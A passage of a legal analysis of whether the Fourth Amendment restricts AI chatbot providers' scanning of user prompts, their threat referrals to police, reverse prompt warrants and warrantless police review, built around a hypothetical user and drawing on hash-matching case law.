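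McDowell asked a federal judge to order the government to return his stolen papers. The judge agreed, reasoning that the government shouldn't use stolen property after the owner has demanded its return. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Day wrote that the Fourth Amendment was meant as a "restraint upon the activities of sovereign authority." No federal official had taken part in the seizure or known of it until months later. McDowell could sue the people who took his papers, but the government could keep the papers as evidence. Justice Louis Brandeis, joined by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissented because the prosecutor knew that the papers were stolen.

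*Burdeau* is 46 years older than *Katz* and doesn't mention expectations of privacy. But its facts show that even a strong expectation of privacy doesn't make a private search unconstitutional. McDowell had every reason to expect that no one would blow open his safe, and the Court still found no Fourth Amendment violation. Cole has a weaker complaint than McDowell did, because he agreed to let the provider look. Even if the provider had broken a promise never to read his chats, he would have a claim against the company, not a Fourth Amendment objection to the excerpts.

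### How much government involvement is enough

If the Fourth Amendment never applied to searches by private parties, the police could avoid warrants by paying burglars. Courts therefore treat a private party as a government agent when the government is involved enough in the search.

The First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, weighs three factors, which it applied to Yahoo in *United States v. Cameron* (2012): how far the government instigated the search or took part in it, what the government intended and how much control it had, and whether the private party mainly wanted to help the government or to serve its own interests. The defendant has to prove the violation. The Ninth Circuit asks only whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or to further his own ends.

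The government's knowledge of a private search is usually not enough to make the searcher its agent. Quimbee's *United States v. Jarrett* describes an anonymous hacker, "Unknownuser," who suggested to federal agents that he would keep breaking into computers to look for child pornography. The agents said nothing to discourage him. A trial judge decided that the correspondence had made him a government agent and suppressed the evidence from William Jarrett's computer. The Fourth Circuit reversed in 2003, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Jarrett* (2003). If agents may stay silent while a hacker offers to commit more crimes for their benefit, the FBI doesn't turn OpenAI into its agent by knowing that OpenAI scans prompts.

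### Drug tests on the railroads

The most important case on the other side is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which shows that the government can turn a private party's search into a government search without ordering it.

The Federal Railroad Administration counted at least 21 significant train accidents between 1972 and 1983 in which alcohol or drugs were a probable cause or a contributing factor. These accidents killed 25 people. In 1985 the agency issued rules requiring railroads to have blood and urine samples taken from crews after major accidents. Another part of the rules, Subpart D, allowed railroads to order breath or urine tests but did not require them to. A railroad could order a test if, for example, a supervisor reasonably suspected that a worker had contributed to an accident, or if a worker had broken certain rules, such as a speed limit.

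Unions challenged the rules. The government replied that the Fourth Amendment didn't apply to Subpart D because each railroad would decide for itself whether to test. This was a reasonable argument, since railroads had their own motive to test. They had banned drinking on duty for about a century and usually dismissed workers who broke the ban.

The justices rejected it after looking at what surrounded the permission:

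1. The rules overrode state laws on the subject, as well as union contracts.
2. The agency had the right to receive certain samples and test results.
3. A railroad couldn't give up its authority to test, even in bargaining with a union.
4. A worker who refused a test had to come off the work that the rules covered.

Justice Kennedy wrote that the government had removed every legal barrier to testing and had made plain both its "strong preference for testing" and its wish to share the results. The Supreme Court held that this was enough encouragement, endorsement and participation for the Fourth Amendment to apply.

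The railroad workers still lost because the Court held that the tests, though searches, were reasonable without warrants. The tests served "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement, since the agency wanted to prevent accidents rather than prosecute anyone. So even if Cole proved that his provider was a government agent, he would still have to show that the search was unreasonable.

*Skinner* is also a limited guide in criminal cases. The unions challenged the rules as written, so the Court didn't have to decide why a particular railroad had tested a particular worker. A defendant like Cole challenges one scan by one company, so the company's actual motive becomes evidence.

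### The child abuse image cases

Federal courts have worked out what *Skinner* means for online services mostly in cases about child abuse images. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires providers to report apparent material of this kind to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they learn of it, but doesn't require them to look for it. The center is a nonprofit, but the Tenth Circuit treated it as part of the government in 2016, in the first appeal in *Ackerman*, the AOL email case. Defendants have therefore argued that a company that must report to the center is searching on the government's behalf.

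Thomas McCoy Richardson made that argument in the Fourth Circuit and lost in 2010. AOL's scanning program had matched files he sent in 2004 and 2005 to the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The court rejected his comparison of AOL to the railroads for four reasons, which the law firm ZwillGen explains in *Fourth Circuit Determines that ISP Compliance with NCMEC Reporting Requirements Does Not Trigger Fourth Amendment Rights*. The reporting statute of the time, a predecessor of section 2258A, disclaimed any duty to monitor users. It did not stop AOL from promising customers that it wouldn't monitor them. Its large fines for not reporting gave AOL no reason to look for abuse images, and might even encourage a company to avoid finding them. And its immunity from civil suits covered reporting, not monitoring.

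In *Cameron*, Yahoo received an anonymous tip in March 2007 about images in a photo account. An employee searched the account, and Yahoo sent reports on it and two others to the center. The reports led the Maine police to James Cameron's house. Cameron claimed that the Yahoo employees who searched his accounts probably had strong ties to law enforcement, which the judges called "rank speculation." They found no sign that the government had instigated or controlled the search. They accepted that the government has an interest in fighting child pornography, but held that Yahoo could choose to share that interest.

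Jeremy Stevenson, whose email AOL had scanned, raised the point again in *United States v. Stevenson* (2013). The Eighth Circuit held that a reporting requirement alone doesn't make a provider a government agent whenever it chooses to scan. *Outline of Useful Cases* (Phoebus, 2026), written for defense lawyers in Maryland, lists eight federal appeals decisions from six circuits that reach similar conclusions, in cases involving AOL, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.

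The weak point in these decisions is the evidence about motive. The record in *Cameron* didn't show why Yahoo scanned. The First Circuit presumed that Yahoo had its own reasons and rejected Cameron's Fourth Amendment claim because he couldn't prove otherwise. Stevenson subpoenaed AOL for proof, but a judge quashed the subpoena because its requests weren't specific enough, and the Eighth Circuit agreed. A defendant who needs the company's documents to prove its motive therefore has to describe them specifically before he has seen them.

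When the record includes evidence of a company's motive for scanning, that evidence usually comes from the company. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Google Drive case, a Google employee stated in an affidavit that the company monitors its platform "independently and voluntarily." The court added that Google has a strong business interest in monitoring, because users would probably leave a service known as a haven for abuse material. The explanation is convincing, but Google has an obvious interest in giving it.

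A Kentucky defendant named Miller (not the customer in the bank records case) argued that Google was a government actor because of its "close relationship and collaborative crime fighting efforts" with the center, according to the U.S. District Court's *US v. Miller*. He had also claimed that the center supplied the fingerprints Google searched for, but his lawyer withdrew that claim at argument after reading an affidavit from a Google executive, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky (2017) noted. That would have been his best fact, because if the center is part of the government and writes the list of fingerprints, the government has some say in what the company looks for, although the company still decides whether to use the list.

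Scanning prompts for threats is further from government control than any of this, since no federal law requires Cole's provider to look for threats or report them. His lawyer could point to O'Leary's statement to the Canadian government that law enforcement experts helped OpenAI refine its referral criteria. But advising a company on when to call the police is different from telling it whom to watch, and a judge would want evidence that serving officers had shaped what the classifier flags.

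### A duty to report and a duty to look

Congress could require Cole's provider to report any credible threat it finds. If the law copied section 2258A, including its disclaimer of any duty to monitor, *Richardson* and the decisions that agree with it would apply almost directly, so the scan would still be private and the report lawful.

A reporting duty would nonetheless work worse for words than for images. A fingerprint either matches a known image or doesn't, but deciding whether a man is serious about attacking a warehouse takes judgment. Even for images, the Fourth Circuit reads "apparent" in section 2258A to include files that may turn out not to be abuse material. A provider that faced fines for missing a threat could report novelists along with people planning attacks, or scan less to avoid learning of threats, as the *Richardson* judges thought a company might.

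A law that required providers to scan for threats and send them to the police would surely make the scanning a government search, since permission was enough in *Skinner*. Every user's chats would then be searched without a warrant or any suspicion of the user, and prosecutors would have to defend the search as reasonable. The special-needs exception would probably not help them much. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed positive results to the police, because the immediate purpose was to gather evidence for law enforcement. A legislature that made scanning compulsory to convict more people like Cole could therefore lose some convictions, so the disclaimer in section 2258A protects prosecutors as well as users.

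Twelve states have laws requiring providers of "companion" chatbots to have protocols for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for pointing the user to crisis services, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Companion chatbots keep up a relationship with the user, although some states define the term broadly enough to include most conversational bots. Most of the laws make the protocols a condition of offering the chatbot in the state. Several extend the protocols to other harms, including violence to others, and Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

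Cole's lawyer could argue that these laws go further than Subpart D, because they require a company to look, while Subpart D left the railroads a choice. But the chatbot gives the user a helpline number, and the state doesn't receive the results. Similarly, a building code may require a landlord to install a smoke alarm in a tenant's bedroom, but few people would say that the state is searching the room.

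The comparison is weaker when the harm is violence to others. Suppose a state requires Cole's provider to detect threats against other people, and the provider then refers him to the police under its own policy. The law would have required the scanning but not the referral. *Skinner* helps Cole on the required scanning, but its emphasis on the government's wish to share the results hurts him on the voluntary referral. The outcome might depend on whether the provider was already running the same classifier before the law passed, as OpenAI and others were. No court appears to have decided such a case, and it is probably the closest question about automated scanning under current law.

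### When the police ask a company to keep watching

If the provider instead reported Cole but left his account open, and the detective asked it to send him whatever Cole wrote over the next week, an employee would be reading those chats because a police officer asked. Under the First Circuit's factors, the government would have instigated the search, and the provider's main purpose would be to help the government.

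The phone company in *Smith v. Maryland* installed its pen register at the request of the Baltimore police. The state appeared to concede that this made the company the police's agent, and the justices assumed state action. Smith lost because he had no protected interest in the numbers he dialed. Cole's words have a much better claim to protection, so Cole would probably win unless the detective had a warrant or could show an emergency.

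Police and providers rarely work so separately. Carsten Rosenow used Yahoo and Facebook messages to arrange to abuse children in the Philippines, and police arrested him on his return to the United States. The investigation began when a money transfer company told Yahoo about users selling child pornography made in the Philippines. Yahoo linked those accounts to more than 100 others, including Rosenow's. According to Lexipol's *United States v. Rosenow aka Senta*, Yahoo's investigators were so alarmed by what they found that they also contacted the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations directly.

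In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), two Ninth Circuit judges held that Yahoo and Facebook had not acted for the government, since both had their own reasons to rid their services of child exploitation, even if they also wanted to help the police. Judge Susan Graber agreed about Facebook but dissented about Yahoo's searches of Rosenow's chats. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Wrestles with Factors that Make an Electronic Service Provider* traces her conclusion to the companies' user agreements and warns that her analysis would have far-reaching effects.

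Her dissent is the best guide to how an AI provider might lose one of these cases. A provider's threat team that sends a few referrals a year has little to worry about. One that exchanges messages with the same agents every week, learns which suspects interest them and goes back to those accounts for more is much closer to Yahoo, which one of the three judges thought had gone too far. This could happen without an order from the police. For example, a detective could tell the provider how useful its last report was, and its staff could then look harder at the next account.

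### Warrants that start from a prompt

A reverse prompt warrant leaves no doubt about the government's involvement, because the police compel the provider to find whoever typed a given prompt.

Federal investigators obtained what appears to be the first such warrant in September 2025, in a child exploitation case. According to the Congressional Research Service, the investigators knew the suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover investigator about two distinctive prompts he had given ChatGPT, neither connected to the crime, and shared the replies. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, an all-powerful alien from *Star Trek*. The warrant identified him by that prompt, which it dated to about April 18, 2025, and by ChatGPT's answers. It ordered OpenAI to disclose the matching user's name, login details, IP addresses and session history for that month.

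In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn writes that a Homeland Security agent in Portland, Maine, swore the affidavit. The agent cited the Stored Communications Act, and she tentatively reads the citation as a sign that the federal government thinks the Act covers AI companies and requires a warrant for prompts. She also mentions the law professor Paul Ohm's argument that the Act probably doesn't authorize reverse searches of any kind.

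This warrant was narrow for a reverse warrant. The suspect had volunteered the prompt, and very few people would have asked ChatGPT that question in mid-April. If someone had actually attacked Cole's warehouse, a detective with no suspects might want the names of everyone who had asked a chatbot how to get past a front desk. That list would include people with innocent reasons to ask, such as couriers, salespeople and novelists.

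A company has to look through everyone's data to find a match. *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!*, a *California Law Review* note, reports that Google had to query the location records of 592 million people to answer the warrant that led to Okello Chatrie. Courts haven't settled whether a query like this searches all those people or only the ones whose names come back. The government could argue that the police learn only that the others didn't match. But officers who went through every house on a street to find one pistol would have searched every house, even if they reported only the pistol.

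The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that geofence warrants are general warrants and always invalid. The Supreme Court left that question open in *Chatrie*. As of May 2026, no federal court had issued a binding decision on a reverse warrant for chatbot prompts. Such a warrant clearly involves the government, and after *Chatrie* it probably involves a search, but courts have not settled whether a judge may approve one.

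A provider's own scan and a search under a reverse prompt warrant can run the same software over the same chats. Under *Burdeau*, the Constitution restricts only the second, so a lot depends on what companies agree to do. Pfefferkorn notes that geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States once it began complying with them. Google later changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. OpenAI's policy requires police to "unambiguously identify" the accounts they want, but Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account from a prompt can presumably produce a list of them.

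### Chatbots run by public bodies

A state university that runs its own chatbot for students is part of the government, and so is a city that gives one to its staff. Their scanning is state action from the first prompt. Unlike Cole, their users can therefore show state action, and a court would decide whether they had a protected expectation of privacy and whether the search was reasonable.

Public employees often lose on the first of those points. In an older Fourth Circuit case, a federal agency had warned its staff that it would audit their internet use, and an employee who had downloaded abuse images lost his claim. In *Lowers*, the government tried to use that decision against a Google customer. The Fourth Circuit replied that the agency was part of the government and had warned its employees itself, whereas no one in government had warned Lowers.

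The Supreme Court has been cautious in this area. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California police department got transcripts of Sergeant Jeff Quon's text messages from its private paging company to find out whether the monthly character limit on department-issued pagers was too low for the work. Many of the messages were personal, and some were sexually explicit. The justices assumed, without deciding, that Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and upheld the review because it had a legitimate work-related purpose and wasn't excessive in scope.

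Under *Quon*, a city could probably check its employees' prompts to see whether they were pasting confidential files into a chatbot. The decision gives less support to campus police reading students' chats to look for crimes, because students aren't employees and the purpose is law enforcement. If the university buys the chatbot from a private provider and has it send alerts to the campus safety office, the provider is scanning at a public body's request and may well be its agent. Cole's friend at a state college might therefore have a constitutional claim, though Cole would have none for the same conversation with the same model.

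### Official pressure

Governments can also press a company without passing a law or making a request about any user. In February 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting. The government threatened to regulate chatbots if their makers couldn't show that they had proper safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI promised to work with the government on its referral criteria and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. O'Leary wrote that the ministers had requested the police contacts.

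Lawsuits add to this pressure. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn. British Columbia's suit in California also complains that no warning came.

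A defendant could use these facts to argue that a company's scan is a government search. *Skinner* doesn't require the government to order a search, only to encourage it enough and want to share in the results. Officials have made both plain, and OpenAI has told one government that it will review the thresholds at which its software flags people. If a company lowers a threshold because ministers threatened it with regulation, it is arguably searching on the government's behalf.

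The reply is that OpenAI has its own reasons to scan. It doesn't want its users to kill people, and it doesn't want to lose customers or pay damages. The First Circuit has held that a private party doesn't become a government agent "simply because the government has a stake in the outcome." OpenAI also says it had begun changing its criteria before the shooting. The most direct pressure came from Canada, and American courts generally don't apply the Fourth Amendment to what foreign governments do on their own, so a Canadian minister's demand is unlikely to help a defendant in an American court.

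A company's motive for scanning can't settle alone whether it acts as the government's agent, because the railroads in *Skinner* also had their own good reasons to keep drunk workers off trains. The case against treating providers as agents rests mainly on the absence of the other features of *Skinner*. No American rule overrides a provider's promises to its customers, and some providers promise business customers that they will store nothing. No federal agency has a right to receive reports of threats. A user who objects to scanning can switch providers or run a model at home. Legislatures could change each of these conditions, and each change would strengthen the argument that the provider is the government's agent.

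A court-made duty to warn would probably matter less if it covered only dangers the company knew about, since it would then resemble the reporting duty in *Richardson*. If juries also held companies liable for threats they should have found, companies would face more pressure to scan, but from private plaintiffs rather than an agency that wanted the evidence. OpenAI's position in the Florida case also helps prosecutors elsewhere, because a company with no duty to warn acts voluntarily when it gives a warning.

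Cole's lawyer would have to show that American officials influenced the scan that caught him. General evidence that politicians wanted more reports wouldn't be enough under *Cameron*. The lawyer would need something like an email in which a federal agent asked the provider to lower the score at which its classifier flags a conversation. After *Stevenson*, the subpoena would also have to specify what the lawyer was looking for.

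## What police may read without a warrant after a company's report

If Cole's provider scanned his chats for its own reasons, the Fourth Amendment doesn't stop the detective from reading the excerpts it sent him. But the detective may also want the part of a conversation that the employee skipped, or chats that only software has examined. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, but to go further they need a warrant or an exception to the warrant rule.

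### Films and powder

In *Walter v. United States* (1980), packages of sex films went by mistake to L'Eggs, a hosiery company. Employees opened them and found film boxes with suggestive drawings on one side and explicit descriptions on the other. One employee held a film up to the light but couldn't make out the pictures. The company called the FBI, and agents watched the films on a projector without a warrant.

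Five justices found a Fourth Amendment violation, but for different reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Stewart, reasoned that nobody had seen the films before the FBI did. In his view, the employees could infer from the boxes what the films showed, but running the projector went well beyond that. Justices White and Brennan doubted that a private search could ever excuse a later government one. The four dissenters thought the employees had already learned so much from the descriptions that running the projector added nothing. Stevens, Stewart and the dissenters all measured the FBI's search against what the employees had done, but they reached opposite results.

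Four years later, a majority adopted that measure. In May 1981 a forklift tore a package at the Federal Express office at the Minneapolis–St. Paul airport. Two employees opened it, following company policy on insurance claims. They found a tube made of duct tape, and inside it four nested plastic bags, the innermost containing white powder. They put everything back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent took the bags out again and ran a chemical test on a trace of the powder, which turned out to be cocaine.

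In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held, in a majority opinion by Justice Stevens, that a government agent did not conduct a search when he took bags out of a package that a private company's employees had already opened. There was a "virtual certainty" that the package held nothing else of significance, and looking inside would tell the agent only what the employees had already told him. Looking for himself guarded against errors in their memory, but the Fourth Amendment doesn't entitle a suspect to benefit from such errors. The chemical test did go beyond the private search, but the Court upheld it on a separate ground that applies to contraband.

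Stevens also cautioned in a footnote that police still need a warrant to open a closed container if they have merely heard from a private party that it holds contraband. The Federal Express employees had opened this package themselves and invited the agent to look. Much of the disagreement about automated scanning is over whether a company whose software has matched a file is more like those employees or like an informant with a good tip.

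### When only software has looked

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's hash-matching software recognized one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the email and all four attachments to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, where an analyst opened everything. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, treated the center as a government body and so asked whether its analyst had exceeded AOL's search. He concluded that the analyst had, both by opening the email and by viewing the three images that the software hadn't matched, since either step could have exposed something private and legal. As Raggi noted in *Maher*, Gorsuch didn't decide whether the analyst could have opened only the matched image.

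Two appeals courts have allowed police to open files without a warrant after a company's software matched them to known images. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), a detective opened files that a user had uploaded and Microsoft's software had matched. The Fifth Circuit held that this merely confirmed what the match had already indicated, and compared it to the chemical test in *Jacobsen*. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), about Gmail attachments, the Sixth Circuit rejected that comparison because a person who looks at a picture learns much more than a yes or a no. It still ruled for the police because it thought the officer was virtually certain to see the same images that Google's employees had seen earlier in other files. The court relied on a finding that hash matching is about as reliable as DNA evidence. It also put the burden on Miller to show otherwise.

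The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to known images and given each a code that the industry uses for sex acts involving young children. Nobody at Google or the national center opened the attachments. An agent in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then described the images in an application for a warrant to search Wilson's email. A later search of Wilson's home turned up a thumb drive with thousands of images.

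The judges held that the agent's search went further than Google's because he learned what the images showed and because he was the first person to look at Wilson's copies. A Google employee had at most looked at someone else's copy, and because Fourth Amendment rights are personal, that couldn't reduce Wilson's privacy interest in his own files. A year earlier, a California appeals court had upheld the agent's search of the same four images.

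In *Maher*, Raggi adopted the Ninth Circuit's view. Google had kept only the hash of the original image, and a hash can't be turned back into a picture, so Google couldn't have told the police what either image showed. The police first learned what Maher's image showed when an investigator opened his file. Raggi compared the match to the descriptions on the film boxes in *Walter*, which could justify a warrant but couldn't replace one. She thought police would need a warrant even if matching were nearly perfect, because the agent in *Jacobsen* had reopened the same package that the employees had searched, while Google's reviewer had opened a different file from the one the investigator opened.

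In *Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit agreed in March 2026. Google had matched 156 files and its reviewers had opened 31. A detective then opened at least three files they had not opened. The court also found that the government had offered no evidence of how accurate Google's software was, and held that the trial judge was wrong to borrow accuracy figures from other cases.

Four months later, the Eleventh Circuit sided with the Fifth and Sixth in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), leaving the appeals courts divided three to three. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that a hash differs from a label on a box because software computes it from the ones and zeros that make up the picture, so in his view the hash "is the content." He also read the precedents as concerned with which items the private party examined, not how closely.

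Newsom is right about how software produces a hash, but that doesn't answer Raggi's point that nobody can see the picture in a hash. The two sides disagree about what police must already know before opening a file without a warrant. A reliable match is enough if they only need to know that the file is illegal, but if they must know what it shows, a person has to have looked at it. The second requirement matters more for written conversations, because what is important in them usually depends on the details.

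### Is a flag on text like a hash match?

The closest ruling to a classifier's flag is the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), which concerns video. Google's video tool can flag a file if any part of it matches known abuse material, and it also catches slightly modified copies. The tool flagged videos in Stephen Johnson's Google Drive account, and Google sent 19 reports listing about 220 files that no employee had checked. A Washington detective opened three or four of the files without a warrant. Judge Florence Pan wrote that the court knew of no decision treating an inexact match as a private search. The court declined to be the first to do so and assumed that the detective had needed a warrant.

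A classifier's flag is further from a private search than an inexact match is. Even an inexact match links a file to something a person has seen and judged. A classifier estimates how much new text resembles examples of a threat, and perhaps no one had seen Cole's sentence before. *Brillhart* gives the police little help here, because Newsom stressed that an employee had reviewed the image at the outset and so left open whether a private search requires a human being.

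Accuracy is another difference. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them come from people planning violence. Its classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the rest, a tenth of the error rate in the earlier example of a week's conversations.

| Conversations | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 99,999,900 | about 10,000 |

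Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so an officer who opened every flagged conversation would read about 111 harmless ones for each real plot. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 1.1 million. For 99 percent to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 110 million, which is less than one mistake a day.

Courts quote far smaller figures for hash matching. In *Brillhart*, Newsom cited a guide for judges that puts the chance of two different sets of data sharing a hash at less than one in a billion, and a state manual that puts it at one in about 9.2 quintillion. These figures aren't directly comparable with a classifier's error rate, because each covers a single pair, while software checks every upload against a whole database. If a provider compared 100 million uploads a day with a million known hashes,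 it would make 100 trillion comparisons. At one in a billion, it could get as many as 100,000 accidental matches a day. At one in 9.2 quintillion, it would get about one every 250 years. The courts' confidence is therefore justified only if the true chance is close to the smaller figure.

Neither figure covers human error. In *Lowers*, the judges pointed out that a reviewer may have wrongly labeled a legal image as abuse, and that accurate software would then flag every copy. They cited a Ninth Circuit case in which Facebook's match led an FBI agent to open images that didn't meet the legal definition.

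Even if a stricter classifier got nearly every flag right, the police would know only that a conversation probably contained a threat. *Jacobsen* also required virtual certainty that the police would find nothing else of significance. Cole's chats about the warehouse could easily mention his medication, his former supervisor's home life or a friend's debts.

A flag might not even be enough for a warrant. Raggi thought a hash match may well supply strong probable cause, but a flag that is wrong more than 99 times in 100 falls well short of a fair probability. The officer would also have to explain the technology to a judge. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025) describes a federal trial judge who found a warrant application inadequate because it mentioned hash matches without discussing their reliability. An officer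 with only a classifier's score would need the classifier's error rates, which the provider may want to keep secret.

### Tests that reveal only contraband

Some government tests need no warrant because they can reveal only the presence or absence of something nobody has a right to possess. The chemical test in *Jacobsen* could show whether the powder was cocaine, but if it wasn't, the test couldn't show whether it was sugar or talcum powder. Stevens reasoned that Congress had made it illegal to possess cocaine privately, so a test that revealed nothing else invaded no legitimate privacy interest. He relied on *United States v. Place* (1983), in which the Court had said that a trained dog's sniff of luggage wasn't a search, because it revealed only whether drugs were present and nobody had to open the bag. *Caballes*, the traffic-stop case, extended this to cars.

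Prosecutors could compare a classifier to a drug-sniffing dog. It processes millions of private conversations, but people learn only that it has flagged a few. Judge Raymond Randolph made this comparison for hash matching in a separate opinion in *Johnson*, writing that humans train dogs to detect cocaine and design algorithms to detect child pornography. Cole's provider scans as a private party, so prosecutors wouldn't need the argument to justify the scan. They would use it to argue that police may open whatever the software flagged.

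The argument applies poorly to words because they are rarely contraband. Cole may lawfully write that he hates his supervisor, and a novelist may lawfully ask how a character gets past a front desk. Whether such words are evidence of a crime depends on the writer's intent and other conduct. A list of stolen card numbers is closer to contraband, but there too the crime usually depends on intent. Even in *Jacobsen*, Stevens confined his reasoning to contraband and cited *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Court protected a man's possession of obscene films at home.

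A flag can also reveal more than a test for cocaine does, because a classifier may sort text into categories such as violence, suicide and sexual content. An officer who learns from a flag that a chat probably concerns suicide has learned something intimate about a person who has committed no crime.

The comparison with dogs also doesn't justify opening files without a warrant. Raggi pointed out that officers generally need a warrant to open a closed container even after a dog reacts to it, citing *United States v. Chadwick* (1977), which concerned a footlocker full of marijuana. Cars are an exception because they can drive away and are heavily regulated. The trial judge in *Lowers* had compared Google's matches to a dog's reaction to a car. The Fourth Circuit replied that there was no risk of losing the files, since Google had already copied them and sent them to the national center.

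### What Cole's detective may read

The detective may read the excerpts and, if the provider sends it, the rest of what the employee read. He can study all of it far more closely than the employee did. *Brillhart* describes an earlier case in which FBI agents spent longer than Federal Express employees on the same magazines and videotapes, and the court found no new search. But in *Jacobsen*, the employees had offered the package for inspection. The doctrine doesn't require a provider to hand anything over, so if Cole's provider refuses to send more, the employee's reading doesn't give the detective a right to demand it.

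The law is less clear if the employee stops reading partway through a long conversation, because courts have not settled what counts as one item. The Eleventh Circuit once let agents open twelve boxes after a private party had opened a thirteenth, because all of them were on one shrink-wrapped pallet under one shipping manifest. In another case, it held that an agent needed a warrant to watch a video that the private party hadn't watched, even though that party had watched others from the same collection. The Second Circuit has held that when burglars break into an office and go through its files, the files they leave closed keep their Fourth Amendment protection.

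The prosecutor would call the conversation one document. Cole's lawyer would say that a conversation can change subject at any line, so no one could be virtually certain what the unread messages contain. A judge might well accept the prosecutor's view for a short exchange on one evening. The lawyer's argument is stronger for a thread that runs for months, which is more like a collection of documents.

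The rest of the account is easier to decide. Nobody had opened the year of chats about the divorce and the medication, so if the detective read them without a warrant, he would be in the same position as the FBI agents with their projector. The courts that accept hash matches don't help him, because nobody had matched those chats to anything. The prosecutor might argue that the software had already searched the whole account by scanning it, but that reasoning would let police read every message on any service that scans all its traffic, including messages the software didn't flag.

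A newer problem arises if the provider's AI model summarizes the account and sends the summary to the police before any employee has checked it. The summary might say that Cole is getting divorced, takes medication for anxiety and has complained about his supervisor since the spring. The detective could argue that he may read whatever a company chooses to send him, and that under *Smith v. Maryland* a company's automatic equipment counts as the company. Cole's lawyer could answer with the rule in *Lowers*, which protects a file until a person has looked inside it. A hash reveals nothing to someone who reads it, but the summary would make a police officer the first person to learn about Cole's medication. No appeals court appears to have ruled on this, but *Jacobsen* makes it likely that the detective may read a summary the company volunteers.

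Reading the summary wouldn't entitle him to open the chats behind it, at least in courts that follow *Maher* and *Lowers*. Raggi cited an earlier case in which police needed a warrant to open a parcel even though the person who had packed and mailed it told them it contained stolen goods. That person knew exactly what was inside, whereas a model can misread a joke or invent a detail, and it can't testify about the chats. The prosecutor could argue that opening the chats only checks the summary for mistakes, as the agent in *Jacobsen* checked the employees' memory, but that package held little besides a tube of powder, and Cole's account holds a year of his chats.

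### Emergencies

If Cole writes that he will attack the warehouse tomorrow morning, the detective may not have time to find a judge. Police can act without a warrant in an emergency, which courts call exigent circumstances. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), officers answering a complaint about a loud party looked through a window and saw a youth punch a man, who spat blood into a sink. The Supreme Court held that they could enter without a warrant because they had an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside was hurt or about to be.

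A specific threat that an experienced reviewer has read and believed could meet that standard. A classifier's flag alone almost certainly couldn't, because many flags are wrong. A federal statute determines when a provider may hand over chats in an emergency, but a detective's reading of those chats could still be unreasonable even if the statute allowed the provider to disclose them.

The emergency also limits how much the detective may read. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), an undercover officer was killed in a drug raid, and detectives then searched the apartment for four days, even pulling up carpet. The Court held that they needed a warrant because the danger had passed. The detective in Cole's case could look for the date, the weapon and Cole's location. He might read the divorce chats if they show where Cole is staying. Once officers have Cole in custody and know that nobody else is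 involved, the detective would need a warrant to continue.

Whether an emergency excuses police from getting a warrant also depends on how much time they have. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the Court held that a drunk driver's falling blood alcohol level is not always an emergency, partly because officers can often get a warrant quickly by phone or email. If Cole has picked a day three weeks away, the detective has time to apply for a warrant. Hash-matching cases are seldom urgent. In *Lowers*, more than seven months passed between Google's report and the detective's first look at the files.

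### Why most defendants still lose

Even if police needed a warrant, a court must separately decide whether to suppress the evidence. The table shows what the appeals courts decided about opening a matched file that no employee had viewed, and whether the prosecution could keep its evidence.

| Case | Could police open it without a warrant? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman* (Tenth Circuit, 2016) | Not decided for the matched image; no for the others | Kept in a 2020 appeal, on good faith |
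| *Reddick* (Fifth, 2018) | Yes | Kept |
| *Miller* (Sixth, 2020) | Yes | Kept |
| *Wilson* (Ninth, 2021) | No | Suppressed; conviction vacated |
| *Maher* (Second, 2024) | No | Kept, on good faith |
| *Lowers* (Fourth, 2026) | No | Kept, because the link to the search was weak |
| *Brillhart* (Eleventh, 2026) | Yes | Kept |
| *Johnson* (D.C., 2026) | Not decided | Kept, on good faith and an independent source |

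Wilson succeeded where the others failed partly because the government didn't contest on appeal the trial judge's view that the good-faith exception wouldn't make the evidence admissible if the search was illegal. In *Maher*, Judge Raggi applied that exception because the investigator had reasonable grounds in 2020 to think she needed no warrant. Lowers lost because his charges rested on other files, which officers found only after months of investigation in two states, interviews with his family and his own consent to a search of his phone.

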